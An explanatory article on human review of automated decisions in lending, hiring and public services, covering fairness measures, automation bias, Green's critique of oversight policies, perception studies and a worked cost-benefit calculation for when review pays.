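# Human Review of Automated Decisions: What It Does for Fairness and When Low Risk Makes It Unnecessary

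## What human review is and what fairness means here

Human review of automated decisions means that a person examines a computer system's output about someone and has the power to change it. Banks, employers, welfare offices and online platforms use software to score, rank or decide about people, and regulators often want a person to check the output. Fairness is one of the main reasons, because software can treat one group worse than another, or treat a single person badly for a reason that nobody at the organisation looks at. The check can come before a decision takes effect, when someone complains about it, or months later when an auditor reviews the year's results.

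### A loan application, from score to appeal

A lender uses a statistical model to handle personal loans (the figures here and below are invented). A woman applies for €8,000 to replace her car. The lender's system takes her income from the form and her repayment history from a credit bureau, a company that collects such records. The model uses these to estimate a 23% probability that she will default. The lender refuses anyone above 15%, so the system rejects her application and sends the letter that night. Two weeks later she writes back that the unpaid debt on her record belongs to the previous tenant at her address.

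Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. The loan example shows why that helps. The 23% is a prediction. The mark for refusal is a recommendation if a loan officer still has to agree to it, and a decision if nobody does. Sending the letter is execution. A person could check the process between any of these steps. An officer could read each refusal before the letter goes out, or watch the evening's refusals on a screen with an hour to pull any that look odd. A complaints handler could reopen the file when the woman writes back. An analyst could compare the whole quarter's refusals by sex, age or neighbourhood. A manager chose the 15% cut-off before any of these applications arrived, and that choice probably affected more outcomes than all the later checks together.

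A score can amount to a decision. If a lender rejects everyone below a certain bureau score, the bureau has in practice decided, though it never saw the loan. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) cites the *SCHUFA* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human involvement come from control engineering. A human *in the loop* approves each output. A human *on the loop* monitors the system and steps in on exceptions. A human *out of the loop* takes no part in individual outputs. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, a study of recruiters at a Danish job portal, give the example of collision detection, where people react too slowly to help.

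Baum and Laux offer a clearer test than the image of a loop by asking what happens if the person does nothing. The person is a "gate", and in the loop, if no output can take effect without them, and a "switch", and on the loop, if the output goes ahead anyway. An officer who must approve each refusal is therefore in the loop, while an officer who has an hour to veto refusals is on it, even if both read the same screen. A less comfortable result is that a compulsory sign-off counts as in the loop however routine it has become, even when a clerk clicks through 400 refusals a day.

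We can therefore learn little about the quality of a check from its position in the process. EU data protection law requires a reviewer with the authority, information and time to reach a different result. The consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) equates a decision "based solely" on automated processing with one that lacks meaningful human intervention. From here on, a *fully automated decision* likewise means one that takes effect without any person having really considered it, even if a person clicked the button.

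Some writers would stop using the word "loop". *Humanwashing* (2026) traces the metaphor to early diagrams of remotely operated machines, in which a sensor reports what the machine has done, a controller adjusts it, and a human supervisor can join the circuit. The paper objects that decision systems have no such feedback path. This seems right for the lender. If the woman borrows elsewhere and repays every instalment, the officer who confirmed her refusal never hears of it and so cannot learn from the mistake. The terms are too well established to avoid, but they suggest more feedback than most reviewers get.

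Timing matters as much as position:

- **Review before effect** can stop a wrong decision from reaching the person. Baum and Laux put overnight batch checks here too, because what counts for them is whether someone can intervene before the output takes effect, however long that takes.
- **Review on appeal** starts from a decision that already stands, and usually only because the affected person asked for it. It can reverse that one decision. Baum and Laux's timed categories do not hold it comfortably, since their after-the-fact reviewer changes how the system behaves in future and leaves past outputs alone.
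- **Review of the whole system's results** looks at many outputs together and leads to a new cut-off, a retrained model or a withdrawn one.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting the report on one patient, from longer-term, systemic oversight, such as a designer watching for a gradual loss of accuracy across many patients. They class monitoring fairness between groups as systemic oversight. It belongs there because an officer can find each of a hundred refusals defensible without knowing that one neighbourhood gets twice its share of them.

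### Fair outcomes

Two measures of fair outcomes recur in this field, and they can disagree.

The *selection-rate ratio* is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by another's, so a ratio of 1 means the rates are equal. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 loan applicants from group A and 210 of 500 from group B. The approval rates are 60% and 42%, and the ratio is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70.

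A low ratio does not by itself show that the lender treated similar people differently. Suppose group A has 700 applicants with high incomes and 300 with low incomes, group B has 200 and 300, and the lender approves 78% of high earners and 18% of low earners in both groups. This produces the totals above (546 + 54 for A and 156 + 54 for B), but the ratio within each income band is 1. Kaya and Bogers therefore use a conditional version of the measure, which compares men and women among candidates with suitable qualifications. Somebody still has to decide which conditions are legitimate. If group B earns less because employers discriminate against it, conditioning on income helps explain the gap in approvals but also hides the discrimination behind it.

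A common threshold is the "80% rule", which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Kaya and Bogers explain that the figure comes from guidelines of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination, and is only a rule of thumb that may not suit Europe. It was also designed for hiring, not loans.

Even in the United States, the official standing of the four-fifths rule weakened during 2026. In June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the rule, rest on an unconstitutional reading of the employment discrimination statute. By October the White House was reviewing a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths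 rule*, a report on a human-resources news site, says the EEOC voted 2–1 to do so on 8 December. Employers can still be liable for neutral-looking policies that fall harder on one group, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) had argued in July. For lenders, however, a federal rule in force since 21 July removed the provisions supporting that kind of liability from the main credit discrimination regulation, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). The ratio remains a useful measurement regardless of its legal status.

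The *error gap* is the difference between two groups in how often the decision about them is wrong. Suppose a lender considers two groups of 100 applicants, and in each group 50 people would repay and 50 would not. The lender approves 50 from each group, so the selection-rate ratio is exactly 1. In the first group, it approves 45 people who would repay and 5 who would not. It also refuses 5 who would repay, so it makes 10 wrong decisions. In the second group, it approves 35 who would repay and 15 who would not, and refuses 15 who would repay, so it makes 30 wrong decisions. The error rates are 10% and 30%, so the error gap is 20 percentage points even though the approval rates are equal.

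Suppose a reviewer finds 10 of the 15 mistaken refusals in the second group and *overrides* them, meaning the reviewer departs from the automated output. Wrong decisions in that group fall from 30 to 20, and the error gap halves. But approvals there rise from 50 to 60, so the approval ratio moves from 1 to 1.2. The result is less equal by that measure, even though every correction was right. Anyone who reports that review made a system fairer or less fair needs to say which measure they used.

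The error gap is the harder of the two to measure because it requires knowing the right answer for each case. The lender learns which borrowers default, but not which of the people it refused would have repaid. It can approximate the gap with an *audit sample*, a random selection of files that experienced staff examine in depth, although this measures disagreement with those staff, who have blind spots of their own.

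### Fair process

Neither number measures what the woman with somebody else's debt on her record is complaining about. The lender refused her without giving a reason or hearing her side, and she could object to that even if its error rates were the same across groups. Fair process means that people get reasons for a decision about them, can give their side, and can contest the result with someone who can change it. Whether the process is fair does not depend on whether the applicant gets the loan.

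Under the EU's new consumer credit directive, as summarised by the European Parliament, consumers should be able to obtain human intervention whenever a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing. This includes getting an explanation of the assessment, expressing their view and requesting a review. Member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023).

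The two senses of fairness call for different kinds of review. An analyst who examines all refusals together may find a large gap in error rates between groups, but doesn't hear from the people affected. A complaints handler considers individual cases, but only those of people who complain. If one group appeals less often than another, perhaps because its members expect to lose, reviewers who readily overturn refusals could widen the gap in outcomes.

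### Automation bias

Having a person review the software's output does not guarantee that they check it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated output that one's own check would have shown to be wrong, or to overlook a problem that the software missed but one's own check would have found. Psychologists call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission.

In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice. The officer has the woman's letter about the previous tenant in the file, but sees "23%, refuse" at the top of the screen and confirms the refusal. In an error of omission, the person overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it. Suppose the lender's software flags doubtful files but misreads one applicant's annual salary as monthly. The applicant's income looks twelve times higher than it is, so the file isn't flagged, nobody opens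 it, and the lender grants a loan the borrower cannot afford. A review process that sends people only the flagged files does not catch this second kind of error, however diligent the reviewers are.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU institutions, treats the problem as one that people often overlook. It lists twelve myths, including the beliefs that automation does not affect human judgment and that human supervision stops a decision from being automated. The law firm Fox Rothschild summarised the list in *12 Myths About Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Systems* (2025).

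An officer who confirms 97 of 100 refusals by the software may be deferring blindly or may be working with a good model, and the agreement rate alone doesn't show which. Frequent disagreement doesn't prove careful review either, since overseers can introduce inaccuracies and biases of their own, as Gaube and colleagues warn. Under the most demanding standard they describe, people must correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone. Researchers have measured both kinds of failure, accepting wrong outputs and changing right ones, in controlled experiments.

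It also matters when the person forms a view. Baum and Laux distinguish people who reach a judgment alongside the system from people who reach it *through* the system, whose picture of the case depends on what it shows them. An officer who sees only the model's summary of risk factors has much less to go on than one who formed an opinion from the file before seeing the score, though both have the same power to override it.

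### Risk

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. The standard formula for risk multiplies the same two factors, likelihood and severity. Suppose the lender gets 4% of requests for a higher credit-card limit wrong, and each mistake costs the customer about €40. The expected harm is €1.60 per request. If it gets only 1% of mortgage applications wrong, but each mistake costs €8,000, the expected harm is €80 per application, fifty times as much.

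Total expected harm also depends on the number of people affected. With 100,000 card requests and 2,000 mortgage applications a year, it comes to €160,000 for each product, but the card harm is spread thinly over many people while the mortgage harm falls heavily on about twenty households. This calculation doesn't account for how errors can repeat across applicants. A tired loan officer misreads one file, whereas a software fault affects every applicant with the same kind of record until someone notices.

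The remaining component is reversibility. A card customer who complains can have the higher limit next week, but the mortgage applicant may win the appeal and find that the house has gone to another buyer. An appeal can undo only harm that is still reversible, so reversibility is especially relevant to *when* a person reviews the decision. Some harms are also hard to measure in euros. A refusal based on someone's ethnicity harms them beyond the €40 it costs them.

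In a May 2026 checklist, the EDPS (2026) asks for oversight in proportion to risk, with more formal and robust arrangements where the risk to people's rights is high and lighter ones where it is low. The checklist does not quantify this, and it assumes that oversight works. The first question is whether human review makes decisions fairer at all, in their outcomes or as a process. The next questions are how much review a given risk warrants and how much people can do when a single lender produces more than a hundred thousand outputs a year.

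## The arguments for review, the objections, and what affected people say

Supporters of human review make two kinds of claim. The first is that review improves decisions, either by reducing mistakes or by spreading them more evenly between groups. The second is that a person should take part even if the decisions are the same. Measurements of error can refute only the first. In *Better together?*, a study of the EU's AI Act, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) find both kinds in the literature, namely that a person may correct bias and error, answer for the result, and bring empathy and attention to someone's circumstances.

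### Missing facts and misfiring rules

The simplest argument starts from facts that the software doesn't have:

1. Software scores people on the data it receives.
2. In some cases a fact outside that data should change the decision.
3. A reviewer can learn that fact.
4. The reviewer will give it roughly the right weight, without letting in irrelevant considerations.
5. Review therefore corrects more decisions than it spoils.

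The first three premises are easy to accept. The lender's software has no record that the unpaid debt belonged to a previous tenant, but an officer can learn this by reading the woman's letter. One participant in a survey by Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (*People can change, and patterns can be broken*, 2026) said that strict reliance on data may also misjudge younger adults, immigrants and gig workers, who may simply lack a long credit history.

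Premise 4 is the doubtful one, because reviewers have their own prejudices. An officer with the discretion to believe the letter can also use it to distrust an applicant because of their accent. Participants in the same survey worried about racial bias, the employee's mood that day and pressure to meet quotas. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites experiments in which people gave more weight to whatever the algorithm emphasised, often without realising it. A reviewer who sees "23%" at the top of the screen may therefore know the missing fact and still give it too little weight.

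The argument from unusual cases applies even when the file has all the relevant facts. Whoever writes a rule can't foresee every case, so the rule will sometimes produce a result that doesn't serve its purpose. A person who understands the purpose can notice this and make an exception. For example, the lender's software might treat any three-month drop in income as a warning sign. It would then wrongly flag an applicant whose income fell because she was on parental leave, even though her file shows the leave.

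The lender should add a rule about parental leave, but the next unusual case will involve something else. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues more generally that good judgement can't be reduced to a rule-book, since designers would probably have coded it into the system if it could. But current models learn from examples that nobody has turned into rules, so they may still be able to learn an ability that can't be written down as rules.

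Green's objection is more practical. Organisations usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, and then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one. This objection seems strong against an officer who thinks that 23% should have been 14%, but weaker against one who notices the parental leave, because that officer isn't competing with the model at prediction. But a right to override covers both, and a reviewer who sees exceptions everywhere will undo many good decisions.

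### Reasons that don't depend on better outcomes

The next argument is about fair process. Whoever makes a decision that seriously harms someone, such as a refusal, owes that person a hearing and a reason. Someone who receives an automatic letter gets neither, so a human has to take part.

Hearing from the person affected can lead to a better decision. Corrêa and colleagues describe a teacher who talks to a failing student, learns that the student has an undiagnosed learning disability or cares for siblings at home, and extends the deadlines. People also seem to value being heard for its own sake. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) cites earlier psychological research in which a chance to speak made a decision seem fairer even when that chance came too late to change the outcome.

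*AllotNet* (2026), which presents a model for allocating humanitarian aid, allows the system to build a queue for human review but not to reject anyone on its own. A human makes the final decision, and people can ask that person to explain it.

This argument is weaker when the reviewer cannot explain the decision. An officer who confirmed a refusal because the score was 23% has no further reason to give, and the person refused could learn more from software with a readable formula. *AllotNet* uses weights that a person can read directly. Review on request also helps only those who ask, and Green stresses that many people lack the knowledge or means to do so.

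According to the argument from responsibility, when a decision wrongs someone, somebody should answer for it, compensate the victim and have a reason to take more care next time. Software can't do any of this, and as Corrêa and colleagues point out, it can't be liable because it has no legal personality. A human must therefore be responsible for the decision.

This shows that someone must be accountable, but not that it must be the reviewer. The lender is a legal person, and a court can order it to pay whether or not an officer opened the file. Naming a reviewer can even make things worse. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for a failure can fall on a person who had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which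 protects the technological system.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps that should have kept running, and newspapers reported human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they misjudged it. Managers had also ignored repeated problems with the filter that clogged and set off the accident.

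Green describes how Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The three technology companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers who had used it, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

A loan officer who clicks through 400 refusals a day is in a similar position. Her name is on each one, but she didn't choose the model, the cut-off or the time she has for each file. Gaube and colleagues call this responsibility without agency, and consider the resulting illusion of human control the most serious danger of badly designed oversight. The EDPS (2025) warns organisations against adding a person to deflect accountability for what their systems do.

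The last argument for review is about respect. A credit score is based on how often people with similar records defaulted. On this view, refusing an applicant because of what those others did treats her only as a member of a group, when she is entitled to be judged as an individual by a person. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) calls for a genuine human in the loop in all consequential decisions that affect people's rights and well-being. Green, drawing on the legal literature, takes the narrower view that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision involves ethical and contextual analysis, but that a general right to a human decision may be unwise.

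The narrower view is easier to defend. An experienced loan officer also generalises from past borrowers, only less explicitly, so a human decision isn't automatically an individual one. Applying rules consistently is also a way of respecting people. Green borrows a description of public officials as facing an "essential paradox": they must treat everyone alike by following rules and also respond to each person's circumstances. More discretion helps them respond to individual circumstances but also leaves more room for prejudice. That risk may be justified when a judge sets a sentence, but it is hard to see why anyone should accept it for a credit-card limit.

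None of these arguments supports review in name only. A reviewer who doesn't read the woman's letter hasn't heard her, can't give her a reason and hasn't judged her as an individual. So even a supporter who doesn't care about error rates has to ask how the review is done.

### What a single file can't show

Even an unprejudiced reviewer with plenty of time cannot detect some kinds of unfairness. Suppose 100 people from the north of a city and 100 from the south apply for the same loan. All have similar incomes, and each has exactly one missed payment in the past two years. The lender's policy allows refusal after a missed payment but doesn't require it. The software refuses 30 of the northern applicants and 60 of the southern ones.

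Nine officers then check ten refusals each. In every file they find a real missed payment and a policy that allows the refusal, so they confirm all 90. No one could point to a mistake in any of the files. But the lender has approved 70% of northern applicants and 40% of southern ones, a selection-rate ratio of 0.57, and has refused southerners twice as often for the same missed payment.

More diligence wouldn't have helped, because each officer sees, on average, three or four northern files and six or seven southern ones, a difference that could easily happen by chance. An officer who read all 90 would notice the imbalance but couldn't tell whether that was because more southerners had applied. The useful comparison is with the 70 northerners who got the loan despite a missed payment, but a reviewer who checks refusals doesn't see approvals.

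An analyst with all 200 outcomes can find the gap in a minute, but deciding what it means takes longer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) uses an example from *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024), in which an employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.75, which counts as numerical evidence of unfairness. The overseer or a supervisor often still has to judge whether the output is actually unfair. They should hesitate with numbers this small, since one more invitation to a woman would make the rates equal.

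Better tools can show the reviewer of a single case part of what the analyst sees. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) describes a monitor for an admissions officer at a hypothetical university. As soon as the system scores an applicant, the monitor compares that applicant with relevant hypothetical alternatives and reports signs of unfair treatment. If the lender's software used addresses, such a monitor could change a southern applicant's address to a northern one and show that the refusal becomes an approval. It would probably miss a gap that arose from several seemingly legitimate features, each slightly more common in the south.

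The analyst can also miss individual errors, such as the previous tenant's debt in the woman's file. Hers is one refusal among thousands, and correcting her file would barely change any total.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in government. They comprise 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten documents about two controversial kinds of American risk assessment, one for criminal justice and one for child welfare. By "human oversight" he means a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction, so his criticism is aimed at case-by-case review. He sorted the documents by what they ask for:

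- **Limits on "solely" automated decisions** (20 documents). The best known is Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation. Twelve of these laws expressly let people ask for human intervention after the decision.
- **Human discretion** (14 documents). Staff must be free to depart from the algorithm. Canada's rules for federal agencies, for instance, require a human to make the final decision where the likely impact is high.
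- **"Meaningful" human input** (7 documents). Reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information themselves.

The counts cover only the documents Green chose, so they don't estimate worldwide proportions. All ten risk assessment documents fall in the discretion group, and he selected those tools because they were controversial.

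His first finding is that the policies lack empirical support. A ban on "solely" automated decisions is easy to satisfy by having a person rubber-stamp them. Giving people discretion to override the algorithm doesn't reliably help, because most of the research he reviews shows people accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice. He also finds little support for the conditions meant to make human input "meaningful", because explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more, and automation bias persists after training.

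The second finding is that the policies do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can praise an algorithm as more accurate than its staff, answer critics by pointing to the staff who check it, and blame those staff when something goes wrong.

Green's clearest example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a commercial risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But the score is useful only if it sometimes changes a sentence, and when it does, it raises the concern that the court said discretion had resolved.

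Green would move the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution, in two stages. First, an agency would have to justify in writing why it should use the algorithm. He would rule out some uses however accurate the algorithm is, and his main candidate is police facial recognition. For other uses, the agency would assess how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. People should decide alone when the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. A trustworthy algorithm can decide mostly or entirely by itself when little discretion is needed, and too much human involvement could make those decisions worse.

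If the agency wants people and software to work together, it must test them together before launch, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with the staff who will do the job. It should keep monitoring after launch, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

In the second stage, the public or a democratically accountable body reviews the justification, and the agency can't use the algorithm until it has approval. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's consent before using surveillance technology.

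### The reply on behalf of case review

Green would keep human review where evidence shows that it works, and writes that the answer is "certainly not to simply remove human oversight". The disagreement is therefore about which safeguard should come first and who has to prove what.

The best argument for keeping case review is that advance approval cannot catch some errors. A council could examine a benefits model thoroughly and approve it on excellent test results, and a month later the model could attach one resident's debt to another resident's file. The council's examination would already be over, so the affected resident would need someone who can look at the file.

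Second, evidence that reviewers perform poorly is partly evidence that they work in poor conditions. Gaube and colleagues, drawing on *On the Quest for Effectiveness* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024), hold that an overseer must understand enough to recognise when to act and have enough control to do so. They also list time, resources, suitable tools and clear responsibilities as practical requirements, but many reviewers have few of these.

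Green's own survey of the research includes some encouraging results. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many erroneous scores, and people worked better with an algorithm when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. He accepts that better design may help but doubts it can remove the problem. He also warns that more effective reviewers would make it harder to argue against a system that shouldn't exist.

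Green's first finding is about how well people correct algorithms, so it doesn't affect the claim that the woman should get a hearing. His second finding is relevant to that claim, because a sham hearing may be worse than none if it persuades everybody that she has had a real one.

The reply succeeds for mistakes that show up in a single file, and for the right to answer back. It fails for the southern applicants, whom nine careful officers couldn't have helped. The obvious answer is to combine the real-time and systemic oversight that Gaube and colleagues distinguish, but an organisation that says its reviewers make decisions more accurate should still have to prove it, as Green demands. Green's proposal also fits government better than business, because a private lender has no city council to approve its model. A regulator or the lender's own board would have to approve it instead, with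 less democratic authority.

### Whether people find reviewed decisions fairer

Surveys fairly consistently show that people are uneasy about full automation. In research summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), 57% of respondents found automated résumé screening unacceptable, and 56% said the same of automated risk assessment for parole. In a 2018 American experiment covered by the same review, people judged algorithms about as fair as human managers at mechanical tasks such as scheduling, but less fair at hiring and evaluating workers.

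Bosri and colleagues asked 777 people in the United States to rate human and automated decision-making in one of four situations. For mortgages, 72.5% found a human decision acceptable and 46.2% an automated one. The figures for job applications were 75.8% and 44.3%. The gap was smaller for prison sentences (45.7% and 32.9%), and the difference for medical insurance (49% and 48%) was not significant. Participants liked human judgement for its attention to circumstances, and automation for its speed and apparent objectivity. However, the study compared human decisions with automated ones, not with automated decisions that a person reviews.

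In the survey, the 43% of participants who belonged to a minority group were no more favourable to automation than the others. For prison sentences they were slightly less favourable, although that result only just reached statistical significance. People who have suffered discrimination might have been expected to trust software more than they trust officials, and one participant said of automated systems that everyone "would be treated equally and fairly".

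*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) supports the same conclusion. White and non-White respondents judged an ordinary algorithm about equally fair, though non-White respondents viewed an "affirmative" one more favorably. The comparison doesn't include human decision-makers, and minority status is only a rough proxy for experiencing discrimination, so the expectation could still be right for people who have experienced it directly.

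Studies that add a person to an automated process have mixed results. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier experiments in which human supervision made no significant difference to perceived fairness. In one, a person supervised every decision, and in the other, only those where the software had low confidence. In a third study, by Nagtegaal, the effect depended on how complex the task was and on whether participants compared the options side by side.

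Yurrita and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 223 people, about a city that looks for illegal holiday rentals. Some participants read that software sent warning letters by itself, and others read that a civil servant evaluated the software's output and made the decision. Participants considered the second arrangement more competent and more benevolent, although its average benevolence rating was still below neutral (−0.49, compared with −1.68 for software alone, on a scale from −3 to +3). The human role seemed to improve perceived fairness because people thought the decision-maker was more competent and more principled. Perceived benevolence had no significant separate effect on perceived fairness, which weakens the argument for review as mainly a source of empathy.

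Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of why people want these safeguards. They showed 1,919 American job seekers pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which they would rather face. The systems varied at random in who decided, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and which protections they offered. The table gives the average effect of each change on the chance that a job seeker chose the system.

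| Change to the hiring system | Effect on the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +28.7 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | +25.7 |
| Human re-review after a rejection | +15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | +12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | +6.8 |
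| Wrongful rejections cut from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |

Respondents did not value an appeal more when the system made more mistakes, although they should have if they wanted it only to correct mistakes. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a change of less than 5 percentage points as negligible, and the change in an appeal's value stayed within even a stricter limit of 3. This fits the view that people value being able to challenge a decision partly for its own sake. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove this, because respondents may have doubted that appeals work well at a company that makes so many errors. The choices were also hypothetical, and the appeals cost nothing.

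The conflict with the earlier experiments may be due to differences in the person's role. Wang and colleagues suggest that their respondents reacted to who makes the decision, whereas a lending study that found no effect had only added a supervisor. If so, an organisation shouldn't expect people to feel more fairly treated just because someone monitors the system.

People's preferences are a poor guide to which checks work. Job seekers valued the bias audit least, although only a check across many cases can reveal what happened to the southern loan applicants. They also preferred "AI suggests, human decides" to "AI screens first, human decides" by just 3 points, and the margin didn't grow as wrongful rejections became more common. But only the first arrangement has a human look at the applications that the software would reject. An employer whose reviewer never opens a rejected application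 could therefore still win about nine-tenths of the approval that human involvement brings.

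## Calculating how much review a risk warrants

An organisation can estimate whether checking a particular kind of decision is worth the money by comparing the harm the check prevents with the harm it causes and what it costs. It can't judge this from people's wish to have a human involved.

### What one check is worth

The calculation needs five quantities:

- *e*, the error rate: the share of automated outputs that are wrong
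- *d*, the *detection rate*: the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch and correct
- *w*, the rate of wrong overrides: the share of correct outputs that reviewers overturn
- *H*, the harm from one wrong decision
- *c*, the cost of one check

A check prevents harm when the output is wrong and the reviewer corrects it, which happens in a share e × d of cases. It causes harm when the output is right and the reviewer overturns it, which happens in a share (1 − e) × w. Review therefore pays when

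(e × d × H) − ((1 − e) × w × H) > c

Suppose the lender's software gets 5% of personal loan decisions wrong, and each mistake does €2,000 of harm (all the loan figures in this section are invented). Loan officers catch 40% of the mistakes, wrongly overturn 1% of the correct decisions, and spend €15 worth of time on each file. They prevent 0.05 × 0.40 × €2,000 = €40 of harm per file and cause 0.95 × 0.01 × €2,000 = €19. The net gain is €21, which exceeds the cost of review by €6. If the officers catch only 30% of the mistakes, they prevent €30 of harm and the net gain falls to €11, which is less than the cost of review. Review breaks even when officers catch 34% of the mistakes.

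The €19 is easy to overlook because officers overturn only one correct decision in a hundred. But there are nineteen correct decisions for every wrong one, so these mistakes cancel almost half the benefit of their review.

For the same reason, high stakes alone don't justify review. If the software gets only 2% of decisions wrong, the same officers correct 8 wrong decisions in every 1,000 and wrongly change 9.8 correct ones. Review then makes decisions worse on average even if it costs nothing, and a larger H increases the loss. With officers of this skill, this happens whenever the error rate is below about 2.4%.

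Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a closely related rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Review is worthwhile if the chance that an output is correct is below 1 − r − c/H, where r is the chance that the decision is still wrong after review. In the loan example, r is 3.95%, with 3% from mistakes the reviewer misses and 0.95% from mistakes the reviewer introduces. The limit is then 95.3%, so review is only just worthwhile for software that is 95% accurate. Lonkar wants organisations to record missed mistakes and needless changes separately. That seems wise, since reviewers who miss mistakes need different training from those who make needless changes.

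A bad song recommendation from a music service wastes a few seconds of the listener's time, worth perhaps 5 cents. At the same rates as for the loans, review would prevent 0.1 cents of harm per song and cause about 0.05 cents. A reviewer paid €30 an hour who spends ten seconds on a song costs about 8 cents, so reviewing songs individually would cost more than it saved even if every recommendation were wrong and the reviewer never made a mistake.

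### Why the inputs don't stay fixed

The loan result depends heavily on the detection rate. Experiments have measured this rate in several settings, but an organisation can't simply copy a figure from one of them, because the rate depends on how the organisation runs its reviews.

When software flags suspicious files for staff to check, the share of mistakes corrected is the share the software flags multiplied by the share of those that staff put right. If both rates are 80%, 64% of mistakes are corrected. If either one drops to 60%, the total is 48%. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated payment errors in SNAP, the American food benefit programme. With AI-flagged review, 17 jurisdictions reached the target when staff corrected 60% of the real errors put in front of them, and 21 did when staff corrected all of them. Varying the AI's detection rate between 60%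 and 100% produced the same two counts. An agency that pays for a better flagging model but neglects the staff who handle the flags may therefore gain little. Failed corrections also use up staff time.

Reviewers can catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when those targets are rare, so checking very accurate output can become more expensive. Suppose the lender's new model makes 3% errors instead of 5%. If the officers still catch 40%, the gain from review is €24 − €19.40 = €4.60, well below the €15 cost. If they also become less alert and catch only 30%, they do slightly more harm than good. The lender should therefore redo the calculation after each upgrade, even if the review process stays the same.

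Detection also depends on how thorough the check is, but a quick check can save more time overall than a full one. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI model reviewing AI-written drafts, so its numbers may not apply to human reviewers. Each lookup took 3 minutes, a full check took nine lookups, and each missed error meant 10 hours of lost time. A full check therefore saved time overall when more than 27/600 = 4.5% of drafts were wrong. But the reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup and 48% with three. At a 5% error rate, a full check saves 30 minutes per draft and takes 27, a net gain of 3 minutes. A single lookup saves 9.6 minutes and takes 3, a net gain of 6.6.

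An organisation also needs evidence for the error rate, particularly if it wants to argue that the rate is low enough to skip review. Lonkar calculates that it must check about 2,995 independent cases and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 output in 1,000 is wrong. Checking 300 cases without finding an error shows only that the rate is below about 1%. Files with a common source aren't independent, so the number of cases needed is often higher.

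### Two groups with different error rates

A single error rate can hide a difference between groups. Suppose the software gets 8% of decisions wrong for group A and 3% for group B, and officers wrongly overturn 1% of the correct decisions in both. The table shows wrong decisions per 1,000 applicants in each group. The counts after review include both the mistakes officers missed and the ones they introduced.

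| | Group A | Group B | Total | Error gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 80 | 30 | 110 | 5.00 |
| Officers catch 40% in both groups | 48 + 9.2 = 57.2 | 18 + 9.7 = 27.7 | 84.9 | 2.95 |
| Officers catch 20% in A and 60% in B | 64 + 9.2 = 73.2 | 12 + 9.7 = 21.7 | 94.9 | 5.15 |

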